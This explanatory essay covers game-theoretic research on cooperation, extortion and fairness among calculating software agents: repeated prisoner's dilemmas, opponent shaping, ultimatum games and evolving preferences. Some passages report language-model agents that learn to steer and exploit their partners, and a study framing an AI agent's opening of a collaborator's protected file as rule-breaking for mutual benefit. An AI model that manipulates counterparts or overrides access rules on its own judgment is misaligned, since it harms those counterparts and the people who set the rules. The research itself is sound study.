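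Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game. If players also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both, the lending agents refuse only in the last 3 + 4/ε nights. For ε = 0.1 that is 43 nights, so in a contract of 1,000 nights both would lend on at least the first 957. At the same ε, the limit guarantees no lending in a ten-night contract. The limit is also higher than necessary. When ε = 1, an agent is certain of facing tit-for-tat and should refuse only on the last night, but the limit allows seven nights of refusal.

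Cooperation can survive even if the only doubt is about what the partner knows. Suppose both agents calculate and the first knows this about the second, but the second isn't sure that the first knows. The second returns loans, hoping to pass for a reciprocator, and the first cooperates because it also earns more that way. Easy calculation would unravel cooperation here only if the agents also had extremely good information about each other.

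However, cooperation also depends on what agents suspect about each other. An agent would have more reason to refuse to lend if it suspected that its partner would lend unconditionally. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues assume that each player sees a small probability that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. If only one player believes the other might have this preference, both defect in every round.

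Doubt about when the game will end can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* provides some evidence for the 1982 model from a direct experimental test, in which the model predicted people's play well.

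### Extortion

The main objection to this view is that a partner can exploit a calculating agent's flexibility. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best response to such a strategy is to cooperate, even though the extortioner then earns more.

A stingy version of tit-for-tat is enough to show how this works. Suppose the extortioner never lends first, never forgives a refusal and returns a loan only with probability r. If its partner lends on a share s of nights, the extortioner lends on a share rs. Over a long game, their average payoffs are

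extortioner: bs − crs = (b − cr)s

partner: brs − cs = (br − c)s.

The ratio between the two payoffs is (b − cr)/(br − c), and the partner cannot change it because s cancels out. With r = 2/3, the extortioner earns twice as much as its partner. Both payoffs rise with s, so the partner does best by lending every night, which gives it 1.67 and the extortioner 3.33. At r = 1/2, the payoffs are 1 and 3.5, the same division as in the folk theorem example. At r = 0.3, the partner still does best by lending every night, although it gets only 0.2 and the extortioner gets 3.7. Press and Dyson proved that such strategies exist for the prisoner's dilemma in general, and Hilbe and colleagues extended the result to games that may end after any round. With r = 2/3, the extortion works on the lending agents if δ is above 0.375.

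A calculating agent could hold out for better terms by refusing to lend, but it would lose 1.67 a night and gain nothing unless the extortioner eventually changed its rule. The extortioner must not calculate its own best response. If its partner lends every night regardless, that best response is to stop lending altogether and earn 4 instead of 3.33, and a partner that expected this would have no reason to lend. The advantage therefore goes to an agent that is committed to a rule and faces one that adapts. Computing best responses easily doesn't help the adapting agent, because it only makes that agent accept the extortioner's terms sooner.

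#### Extortion in evolving populations

Two extortioners earn nothing from each other because neither lends first. In a large population of extortioners with r = 2/3, a lone agent that always lends averages 1.67, far more than the extortioners, which mostly meet one another. Hilbe and colleagues conclude from this and from earlier simulations that extortion cannot spread very far within a single population. It may instead help cooperation evolve, since extortioners can displace defectors and then lose ground to more cooperative strategies. Selection then often favors generous strategies, whose users never earn more than their partners but still give them a reason to cooperate.

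However, when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and their symbionts, extortion can emerge in whichever population adapts more slowly, because the faster one learns to cooperate unconditionally. Software markets could easily have this structure. A large platform that revises its trading rules once a year might extort from customers' agents that compute a new best response every night.

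Agents that calculate their best responses don't usually become extortioners. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, searched for the best strategy with one round of memory against given opponents and found that it was often not extortionate. An agent can also protect itself while cooperating by playing as a friendly rival, which cooperates fully with others using the same strategy and never earns less than its opponent. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, a supercomputer search found a few such strategies among those that remember three rounds, and they resisted replacement in populations of any size. The analysis assumes that players give future rounds the same weight as the present one.

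#### Extortion against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched 60 students with computer programs for 60 rounds each. Half of the students faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. The instructions didn't mention that the opponent was a program. In each round, mutual cooperation paid both players €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10, while a lone defector received €0.50 and the cooperator nothing. Students would earn the most against every program by cooperating fully.

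The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs. The more extortionate of the two averaged €0.192 per round, compared with about €0.24 for the generous programs. If the students had always cooperated, that extortionate program would have made about €0.37 per round and the students about €0.19. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

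Against the more extortionate program, students who cooperated 10 percentage points less often reduced their own payoff by €0.011 per round and the program's by €0.029. The students who resisted extortion were following something like a fairness norm, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Some students may not have had time to work out the best response, but the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. The norm made extortion less profitable than generosity, whereas a population of calculating agents would have given in to it. People may not apply the same norm to machines, however. In a later experiment, participants who knew that their opponent was a computer program cooperated as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones.

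This resistance also has limits when the extortioner has some other advantage. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player could replace a partner. Players with this power who extorted averaged 27.1 cents and their partners received 16.1, while those who didn't extort averaged 22.1. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous ones, and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for outdoing their partners. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort from each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts just made cooperation break down.

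### Agents that learn while their partners learn

The calculating agents above could work out a best response to a known strategy. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they have brought high rewards, has to find one by trial and error, and its partner may be learning too. When each learner treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, both usually learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

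The lending example suggests why. Lending is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the partner lends the next night by more than c/(δb), which is 0.28 at δ = 0.9. Untrained agents act more or less at random, so at first lending barely changes that probability, and refusing earns 1 more per night. Both agents learn to refuse before either learns to reciprocate. After that, an agent that tries lending loses 1 and gets nothing back.

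In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to maximize their own rewards in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each copy's prompt contained the rules and the last pair of moves, and it answered with a single token. The two copies settled on mutual defection.

#### Anticipating the partner's next lesson

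One remedy is for an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, introduced the best-known early method, LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable parameters of the two agents, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though θ₂ were fixed. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets out, a LOLA agent instead increases its payoff after the partner's next learning step, which in this notation is

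V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂),

where η is the partner's learning rate and ∇V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ would raise the partner's payoff fastest. That direction itself depends on θ₁, and the LOLA agent includes this dependence in its calculation.

In the lending example, an agent that returns loans and punishes refusals makes lending more profitable for its partner. The partner's next learning step moves it towards lending, and every additional loan is worth 4 to the first agent. An ordinary learner misses this benefit because it assumes the partner won't change. Two LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat, although each was maximizing only its own payoff.

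*COLA* (2022) analyses a flaw in LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA also requires an agent to know or estimate how its partner learns, and it looks only one learning step ahead.

Later methods avoid these assumptions by letting one agent learn more slowly and observe how the other changes. In the second part of their study, Garcia Segura and colleagues turned one of the two language models into a shaper of this kind. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after every five games and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, the shaper learned to steer the other model into behaviour it could exploit. In a cooperative version of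 the prisoner's dilemma, it led both models to better results. As in the evolutionary models, the agent that adapted more slowly had the advantage, and the payoffs determined whether it exploited its partner or helped both.

#### Extortion that ends in cooperation

In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed that agents first learn to extort from ordinary learners, and that when two agents with this ability meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that the same process can occur without separate roles for fast and slow learners. They trained sequence models, networks that choose each move based on everything that has happened so far. These networks can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters.

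Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that reacted to the last round. It was not told which kind of opponent it had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training methods.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one step at a time. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to a best response. When they froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unequal terms. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then in their parameters. Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioners, which end up with nothing when they meet because their rules never change,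 these agents could adapt to pressure from each other, so their attempts at extortion moved them both towards cooperation.

Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection. One removed the fixed strategies, which left the agents with no reason to learn to adapt within a game. The other told each agent at the start whom it was facing, giving it the exact rule of a fixed opponent or a label for another learner. An agent with this information doesn't have to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves, so the partner has less scope to influence it by changing those moves. The second result is some evidence against the idea that better information helps calculating agents cooperate, but it comes from small networks playing a single kind of game for exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues considered this long enough for networks of that size to behave as if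 the game had no end, though agents that could count the rounds and reason backwards from the last one might not.

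## The view that selection preserves agents committed to fairness

Extortionate strategies do well against calculating agents because the extortioner sticks to a rule while its partner adapts. A commitment to fairness can work the same way. On the third view, an agent known to refuse unfair offers gets better offers than one that would settle for less, and selection preserves such agents no matter how easily the others can compute best responses.

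### Refusing a low offer

One example is an ultimatum game over 10 units, with offers in whole units, in which committed responders reject anything below 4 and calculating responders accept 1 because it is better than nothing. A calculating proposer that can't tell them apart has two sensible offers, 4 and 1. Offering 4 earns the proposer 6, because every responder accepts it. Offering 1 earns 9 if the responder is calculating and nothing otherwise. If calculating responders make up a share k of the population, offering 1 earns 9k on average, which is more than 6 only when k exceeds two thirds. Below that share, the proposer offers 4 to everyone.

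Committed responders thus secure fair offers for the calculating ones as well, which weakens the argument. While k is below two thirds, both kinds of responder receive 4, so selection doesn't favour either. If a few proposers offer 1 by mistake, the calculating responders accept it and earn slightly more, so their share grows. Once it passes two thirds, proposers offer 1, which the committed responders refuse. Commitment earns more than calculation only if proposers have some idea which kind of responder they face, so that they offer 4 to committed responders and 1 to calculating ones.

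*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that most proposers in experiments offer 40–50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%. If the other half would accept anything, an offer of 3 out of 10 earns the proposer 7, while an offer of 1 earns only 4.5 on average. Self-interest could therefore explain much of the proposers' generosity, but it can't explain the refusals.

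### Fairness through reputation

Nowak and colleagues asked whether selection could produce responders that reject low offers. In their simplest model, each agent plays both proposer and responder, and the proposer offers either 4 or 1. Selfish agents offer 1 and accept 1. Fair agents offer 4 and reject 1. Lenient agents offer 4 but accept 1. The table shows each type's total earnings from two games with the same partner, one in each role.

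| | Against selfish | Against lenient | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Lenient | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair | 6 | 10 | 10 |

In a population of only selfish and fair agents, the fair ones take over once they exceed 40%. But lenient agents earn as much as fair agents when no selfish ones are around, so their numbers can drift upward until selfish agents profit from them. In this model, the population always ends up selfish. Unconditional cooperators undermine tit-for-tat in the same way.

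Reputation can stop the drift towards leniency. Suppose that agents who normally offer 4 sometimes learn that a responder accepts less, and offer such responders half a unit less on average. A lenient agent among fair ones then earns 9.5, while the fair agents still earn 10. Selfishness remains stable too, but fair agents now need to make up only 35% of the population to displace selfish ones, and random variation favours fairness in the long run.

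Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that could make any offer and set any minimum demand. A fraction of the agents learned of each accepted deal, and proposers never offered a responder more than the lowest amount they knew that responder had accepted. When nobody learned of past deals, offers and demands fell close to zero. As more agents learned of each deal, both rose towards half the sum.

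Offers stopped near half partly because the model did not let an agent demand more as a responder than it kept for itself as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues note that without this restriction, proposers with full information end up offering almost everything. If a proposer knows that a responder will refuse anything below 9, its best choice is to offer 9. Responders benefit from a reputation for refusing low offers, but this leads to fair splits only if something else limits what they demand.

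### Fairness through noise

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues obtained fair behaviour without reputation. They simulated a Moran process with 100 agents that knew nothing about each other, in which some updates introduced a random strategy. At intermediate strengths of selection, many simulations produced average offers of 30–50% and average minimum demands of 20–35%, similar to those in experiments on people.

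Rejecting a low offer can help an agent in this model because a strategy's success depends on how it does relative to its rivals. Suppose two agents divide a sum of 10, playing once in each role. One offers and demands 4, and the other offers and demands 3. The second agent accepts 4, so the first keeps 6. The first then rejects 3, and neither gets anything. The fairer agent finishes with 6 and the other with 4. When random strategies are rare, a strategy usually competes with one rival at a time, and the most successful strategy offers and demands a third of the sum. When random strategies are very common, an agent meets every kind of partner and does best by offering half and accepting any offer.

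Between these extremes, agents offer more than they demand. Let M be the population size multiplied by the share of updates that introduce a random strategy. If selection is very weak and M is above 1, the most common strategy offers (1 + M)/(4 + 2M) of the sum and demands 1/(2 + M). With 100 agents and 2% random updates, it offers 37.5% and demands 25%.

In the model, strong selection brings back selfish play. Weak selection can represent agents that misjudge how well others are doing, and easier calculation would presumably reduce those errors. To that extent, the model supports the view that easy calculation erodes fairness. But selection can also be weak because bargaining has little effect on an agent's overall success. If an operator replaces agents mainly for writing bad code, selection on how they bargain may stay weak even if they all calculate perfectly.

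Rand and colleagues also had 140 people play a one-shot ultimatum game over $0.40. As the model predicts, offers and demands were higher among participants who found it less clear which people around them were successful. But the study measured this perceived clarity with a single survey question, and the correlation is weak evidence about how the participants' norms arose.

### Preferences that evolve

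The agents in these models inherit offers and demands, whereas under the indirect evolutionary approach they inherit preferences. Each agent works out which action best satisfies its preferences, given its partner's, but its reproductive success depends only on the payoff it actually receives. *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* (Rtischev, 2012) traces the approach to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, and the underlying idea to Thomas Schelling's observation in 1960 that players often gain by committing themselves. In 1987, Robert Frank treated preferences as commitments of this kind, because others who know what an agent wants can predict what it will do and respond accordingly.

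Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005) argue in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* that an agent can earn more by pursuing something other than its own payoff. A slight departure from the payoff-maximizing action barely lowers its payoff directly, because payoffs change little near their maximum. But the departure also changes how other players act, which can affect the agent's payoff much more. They report that some degree of departure is beneficial in almost every game.

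The externality game shows how this works. Suppose two agents each invest in a joint service, and each one's investment makes the other's more productive. If agent i invests aᵢ and its partner invests aⱼ, agent i receives

aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ),

where m sets the scale and κ measures how much the partner's investment helps. Each agent maximizes its own payoff plus α times its partner's, so it invests

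aᵢ = [m + κ(1 + α)aⱼ]/2.

Let κ = 0.5. Two egoists (α = 0) each invest 0.667m and earn 0.444m², but each would earn 0.5m² if both invested m. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a proof by Alex Possajennikov that, if every agent calculates in this way and knows the other's preferences, the only evolutionarily stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), or 1/3 here. Two agents with that weight each invest 0.75m and earn 0.469m². The table gives an agent's payoff, in units of m², for three weights.

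| Agent's weight on partner's payoff | Partner's weight 0 | Partner's weight 1/3 | Partner's weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.510 |
| 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Agents with a weight of 1/3 earn the most in every column. When an egoist meets one of these agents, the egoist earns more, 0.465 against 0.446. But the other agent still earns more than it would as an egoist, because its partner expects it to invest more and so invests more too. An agent with a weight of 1, meaning full concern for the other's payoff, invests so much that its partner's extra investment doesn't make up for it.

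Selection can also favour spite. If κ is −0.5, so that each investment harms the other agent, the stable weight is −0.2 and payoffs are 0.156m², down from 0.160m² between egoists. The approach therefore predicts that agents will be committed to whatever preference leads others to respond in a way that benefits them, and that preference is generous only in some games.

*Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) models fairness more closely. Two players bid in turn for shares of a sum whose size is uncertain, and both get nothing if their bids turn out to exceed it. Players who care only about their own payoff bid too high and often end up with nothing. Players who dislike unequal shares bid less, reach agreement more often and earn more on average. But this result no longer holds if players are even slightly uncertain about their opponent's type. Rtischev likewise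 finds that universal commitment is not an equilibrium if displaying and observing preferences lowers agents' payoffs even slightly.

### When altruism becomes conditional

Selection on preferences can also produce reciprocity. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025), agents play one-shot games and know each other's preferences perfectly. Each agent gives weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.

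An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if λ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and to defect against a defector if λ is below (P − S)/(T − S). An agent whose λ lies between these thresholds is a conditional cooperator. With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.15 values cooperating with a cooperator at 4.5 and defecting at 4.25. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0.75 and defecting at 1. It acts like a reciprocator, although it inherited only a mild concern for its partner and computed its responses from that.

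Salahshour and Couzin started their simulations with purely selfish agents (10,000 in the main version). With T, P and S as above, cooperation evolved when R was greater than 4, but it rose and fell in cycles. Conditional cooperators did well against defectors. Unconditional cooperators then did better than conditional ones, which sometimes failed to cooperate with each other. For example, two agents with λ = 0.15 each cooperate only half the time in the equilibrium the model uses. As unconditional cooperators became common, defectors returned to exploit them.

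When R is below 4, the first threshold is higher than the second, so no value of λ makes an agent a conditional cooperator, and defectors dominate. Conditional cooperation requires T − R to be smaller than P − S, which means an agent must gain less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. This could be true of a joint project in which two contributions are worth more together than separately. In the donation game, however, defecting always saves c, so both thresholds equal c/(b + c), which is 0.2 for the lending agents. Agents with a lower weight never lend in a one-night encounter and those with a higher weight always do, so evolved altruism of this kind would not make their lending conditional.

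### Bargainers that don't calculate

Commitment may survive even when agents cannot observe each other's types, provided that calculation uses some resources. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models negotiations in which some players never change their offers or demands, which gives other players a reason to act equally inflexible. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested this model in the laboratory, participants did imitate the obstinate players, though some conceded to them immediately in their opening demands.

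The theory didn't explain why obstinate players would exist. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, showed that selection could account for them. Players in their model cannot see each other's types, and calculating players have their payoff reduced for their more sophisticated behaviour. However small this reduction is, a population can be evolutionarily stable only if it contains some players that don't calculate. Suppose every agent calculates and they all agree on an even split. An agent that just demands half gets the same share without the reduction, so its type becomes more common.

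This is a strong reply to the claim that norms must disappear when calculation takes few resources, because the result holds as long as calculation takes any resources at all. But the surviving norms need not be fair. Suppose two agents each name a demand, and receive it if the demands add up to no more than 10. If two thirds of agents demand 4 and one third demand 6, both kinds earn 4 on average. A newcomer that demands 5 earns only 3.33 on average, because it gets nothing when it meets an agent demanding 6. The unequal demands persist, although everyone would earn 5 if they all demanded 5.

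The working-paper version of Abreu and Sethi's study describes a similarly wide range of stable outcomes, from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire sum through delay or disagreement. Committed players were most common at the two extremes, where they wasted almost nothing or almost everything. A company whose agents negotiate contracts therefore could not count on a good deal just because it had evidence that rivals' agents stick to their demands.

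### When a fixed action does as well

The altruism that the indirect approach predicts can also disappear if calculation lowers an agent's payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues let some agents in the externality game take a fixed action regardless of their partner's preferences. Suppose again that κ = 0.5 and that every agent has a weight of 1/3 and invests 0.75m. If calculation doesn't lower payoffs, a newcomer that always invests 0.75m earns the same 0.469m² as the others, so neither strategy is evolutionarily stable.

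If calculating slightly reduces an agent's payoff, the fixed-action agents earn slightly more and spread. But they don't respond to what a partner wants, so a preference for helping others no longer brings any benefit. The best response to a fixed investment of 0.75m is to invest 0.6875m, which earns 0.473m². The best response to that is about 0.672m, and so on down to 0.667m, the amount two egoists would invest. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that any reduction in payoff from calculating, however small, makes investing this fixed amount the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single game.

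Both this model and Abreu and Sethi's give simple rules an advantage over calculation, but in this model the rule that survives is the one a selfish calculating agent would have chosen. Altruism does worse in this model when calculating slightly reduces an agent's payoff than when it doesn't reduce it at all. Without that reduction, altruistic calculating agents would at least be neutrally stable, since fixed-action agents could tie with them but not beat them.

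The result changes again when agents play many different games. A fixed-action agent must store a suitable action for each game, whereas a calculating agent can store one weight on its partner's payoff and use it in all of them. Suppose calculation lowers an agent's payoff by r, and each stored number lowers it by s. If K games each call for a different action, the fixed-action agent loses Ks and the calculating agent loses r + s. The calculating agent loses less when r is less than (K − 1)s, so reducing r now favours agents that can put weight on their partners' payoffs.

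DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this trade-off in populations of ten agents playing two externality games, with m = 1 and r = 0.00001. Without a penalty for stored numbers, most populations had payoffs close to the lowest in the simulations. When the games had κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, a penalty of s = 0.0015 was enough for every population to settle on calculating agents with other-regarding preferences. These agents were altruistic on balance if they played both games equally often. If 90% of their games had the negative κ, their total payoffs were again close to the lowest.

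The penalty for each stored number was 150 times the penalty for calculation, which DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge may seem unrealistically large. They reply that developing the ability to calculate takes a fixed amount of effort, whereas an agent must learn a separate rule for every situation and recognise when to use it. Software needs almost no resources to store a rule, so the argument depends on how hard it is to learn and apply the right one. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that agents trained together by reinforcement learning may develop other-regarding preferences, because training often penalises complexity.

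They also find that removing complexity costs altogether could have a benefit. Without these costs, agents could imitate the rest of the population when they interact with it but play the most efficient action with each other. Such agents could displace populations that earn less than they could. In the example with κ = 0.5, the agents would earn 0.5m² from each other.

### Fairness rules as stand-ins for bargaining

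In all these models, a fairness norm survives because of how it affects an agent's payoff. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) proposes that moral rules also serve as shortcuts. Contractualism is the idea that people should act as they would have agreed to act under suitable bargaining conditions. Negotiating every case would take too much time and information, so people reuse rules that usually come close to what they would have agreed. If fairness rules are shortcuts of this kind, an agent with more computing power could work out a better agreement for the case at hand.

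The Nash bargaining solution is one standard for the ideal agreement. It maximizes the product of the parties' gains compared with having no deal. Levine and colleagues give the example of 10 tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving every token to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but leaves the first with nothing. The Nash solution gives each person five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

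A rule can fall well short of this standard in unusual cases. Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game over 10 units could earn 7 by dealing with someone else. A responder that refuses anything below 4 leaves the proposer at most 6, so the proposer goes elsewhere and the responder gets nothing. The Nash solution maximizes (x − 7)(10 − x), where x is the proposer's share. This gives the proposer 8.5 and the responder 1.5, which is more than either would get without a deal.

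A better approximation of bargaining may also give a less equal split than the rule it replaces. In the example, the responder gets only 1.5 because it has no alternative. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people divided resources much as the Nash solution predicts and considered the result fair. They also acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. So whether more computation improves fairness depends partly on whether fairness means mutual benefit or protection for the weaker party.

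Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. An agent would choose among methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by comparing the expected mutual benefit with the resources each method requires. As computing resources become more plentiful, simulating the negotiation becomes worthwhile in more cases.

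One study tested four language models on 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. In half of the situations, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on these harder ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation answered both kinds almost perfectly but used the most tokens. Models told to choose the method that suited the case used a number of tokens between the two and tended to be accurate.

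The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal as their standard. So the near-perfect scores show that models can apply the method when told to, but not whether the people affected would accept the results. An agent with spare computing power also won't necessarily use it to apply the method. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, found that people relied less on general rules and more on effortful reasoning when the stakes were higher, but the evidence for language models was mixed. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use.

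Simulated agreements are also only as reliable as the reasoning behind them. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed their moral judgments in 0–22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

An agent that simulates a negotiation to find a mutually beneficial agreement differs from the calculating agents discussed so far, which simply maximize their own payoff. A calculating agent could run the same simulation to find out what its partner expects, then break the agreement whenever that gave it a higher payoff. More computation would make the first agent fairer but the calculating agent better at exploiting others. Selection may still favour the first agent. Levine and colleagues note that in many evolutionary models, though not all, populations arrive at Nash bargaining solutions without any agent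 reasoning about them.

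## How the cost of computation affects conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation takes some computation. An agent that returns loans has to remember what its partner did, and an agent that plans to refuse on the last night of a contract has to count the nights. Cheaper computation makes both tasks easier, so it could protect cooperation or undermine it.

### Strategies as machines

Game theorists often measure how much memory a strategy needs by writing it as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, and counting its states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. An agent that always lends needs one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for lending and one for refusing. A strategy that answers a refusal with exactly three refusals before lending again needs four.

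An agent that lends to a tit-for-tat partner for 99 nights and refuses on night 100 needs 100 states. The partner lends every night, so the agent can't tell from the partner's moves which night it is and needs a different state for each one.

Suppose the two firms have a 100-night contract and each state lowers an agent's total payoff by k. The table shows what four strategies earn against tit-for-tat, with b = 4 and c = 1 as before.

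| Strategy | States | Total before the charge | Total at k = 0.02 | Total at k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lend | 1 | 300 | 299.98 | 299.995 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 300 | 299.96 | 299.99 |
| Lend for 99 nights, then refuse | 100 | 301 | 299.00 | 300.50 |
| Never lend | 1 | 4 | 3.98 | 3.995 |

In a contract of known length, lowering k, the cost per state, can destroy cooperation. Refusing on the last night, night 100, saves an agent 1 but takes 98 more states than tit-for-tat. Those states reduce its payoff by 1.96 at k = 0.02, which outweighs the saving, but by only 0.49 at k = 0.005, which does not. Counting the nights is worthwhile only if k is below 1/98, or about 0.0102. Once agents count, refusing from night 99 onwards takes one state fewer than refusing only on night 100. Each further step of the backward induction gains an agent 1 and also saves it k.

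The first two rows show the opposite effect. An agent that always lends earns k more than a tit-for-tat agent, so unconditional lenders spread. Once they make up about 75% of the population, an agent that never lends earns more than anyone else. A lower k slows the spread of unconditional lenders and reduces the number of defectors needed to prevent it. An unconditional lender loses 100 to a defector over the contract and a tit-for-tat agent loses only 1, so if defectors make up a share y of the population, tit-for-tat earns 99y − k more than unconditional lending. This is positive when at least one agent in about 5,000 is a defector at k = 0.02, or one in about 20,000 at k = 0.005.

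Suppose newly arriving defectors always make up 0.1% of agents. Tit-for-tat then does better than both the unconditional lender and the agent that counts nights if k is between about 0.010 and 0.099. Below that range, agents count the nights, and above it, they stop checking whether their partners return loans. An open-ended relationship has no last night to count to, so lowering k only helps tit-for-tat.

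### Memory that cooperators never use

In theory, even a slight preference for using less memory can undermine cooperation. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who choose machines to play an endless game. They care first about their average payoff and prefer machines with fewer states only when payoffs are equal. When two tit-for-tat machines play each other, neither enters the state in which it defects, so either player can remove that state without lowering their payoff. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium. Rubinstein also required that no player would want to switch machines at any later stage, which rules out any state that eventually falls out of use. Under these conditions, full cooperation cannot be the outcome.

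Taking turns is the only pattern besides constant defection that survives. One agent could lend on odd nights and the other on even nights, for an average of 1.5 each instead of 3. Each agent then already uses its refusing state every other night, so it needs no extra memory to threaten its partner. If the partner misses a turn, the agent stays in the refusing state until the partner lends.

Cooperation fares better if players choose their machines once and keep them. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) shows that the equilibria of this version include a strategy called tat-for-tit. A tat-for-tit player refuses to lend until its partner has also refused, then lends as long as its partner does. Two such players lose one night of lending and cooperate from then on. Neither gains by switching to a machine with one fewer state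 that always lends, because tat-for-tit never lends to such a partner.

Penalising agents for reacting to their partner damages cooperation more than penalising them for memory. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, also penalised machines for the number of different states that can follow each state. The only evolutionarily stable strategies left were equilibria of the one-shot game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means constant defection. An agent that checks its partner's move needs at least two possible next states, but among cooperators it only ever uses one of them. An operator that removes checks to save money because they never find anything would undermine cooperation in the same way.

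### Rare encounters and saved states

Economists disagree about whether selection would remove unused memory. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, modified the standard test of stability and found that a population of tat-for-tit players can survive. More generally, only outcomes that maximize the players' total payoff pass their test. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, applied the standard test to the same game and found that constant defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

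The two tests differ in how they treat a newcomer that earns as much against the existing population as its members earn against each other. Volij's test next compares the number of states, so a simpler newcomer succeeds even if it would do badly against other newcomers. Binmore and Samuelson's test first compares payoffs in the rare encounters with newcomers, and counts states only if those payoffs are also equal. The lending example suggests that Volij's order is appropriate when k is greater than 99y, because the saved state then matters more than the rare defectors, and that Binmore and Samuelson's is the better approximation when defectors are common enough to make 99y larger. When memory takes fewer resources, k is smaller, which favours Binmore and Samuelson's more optimistic result.

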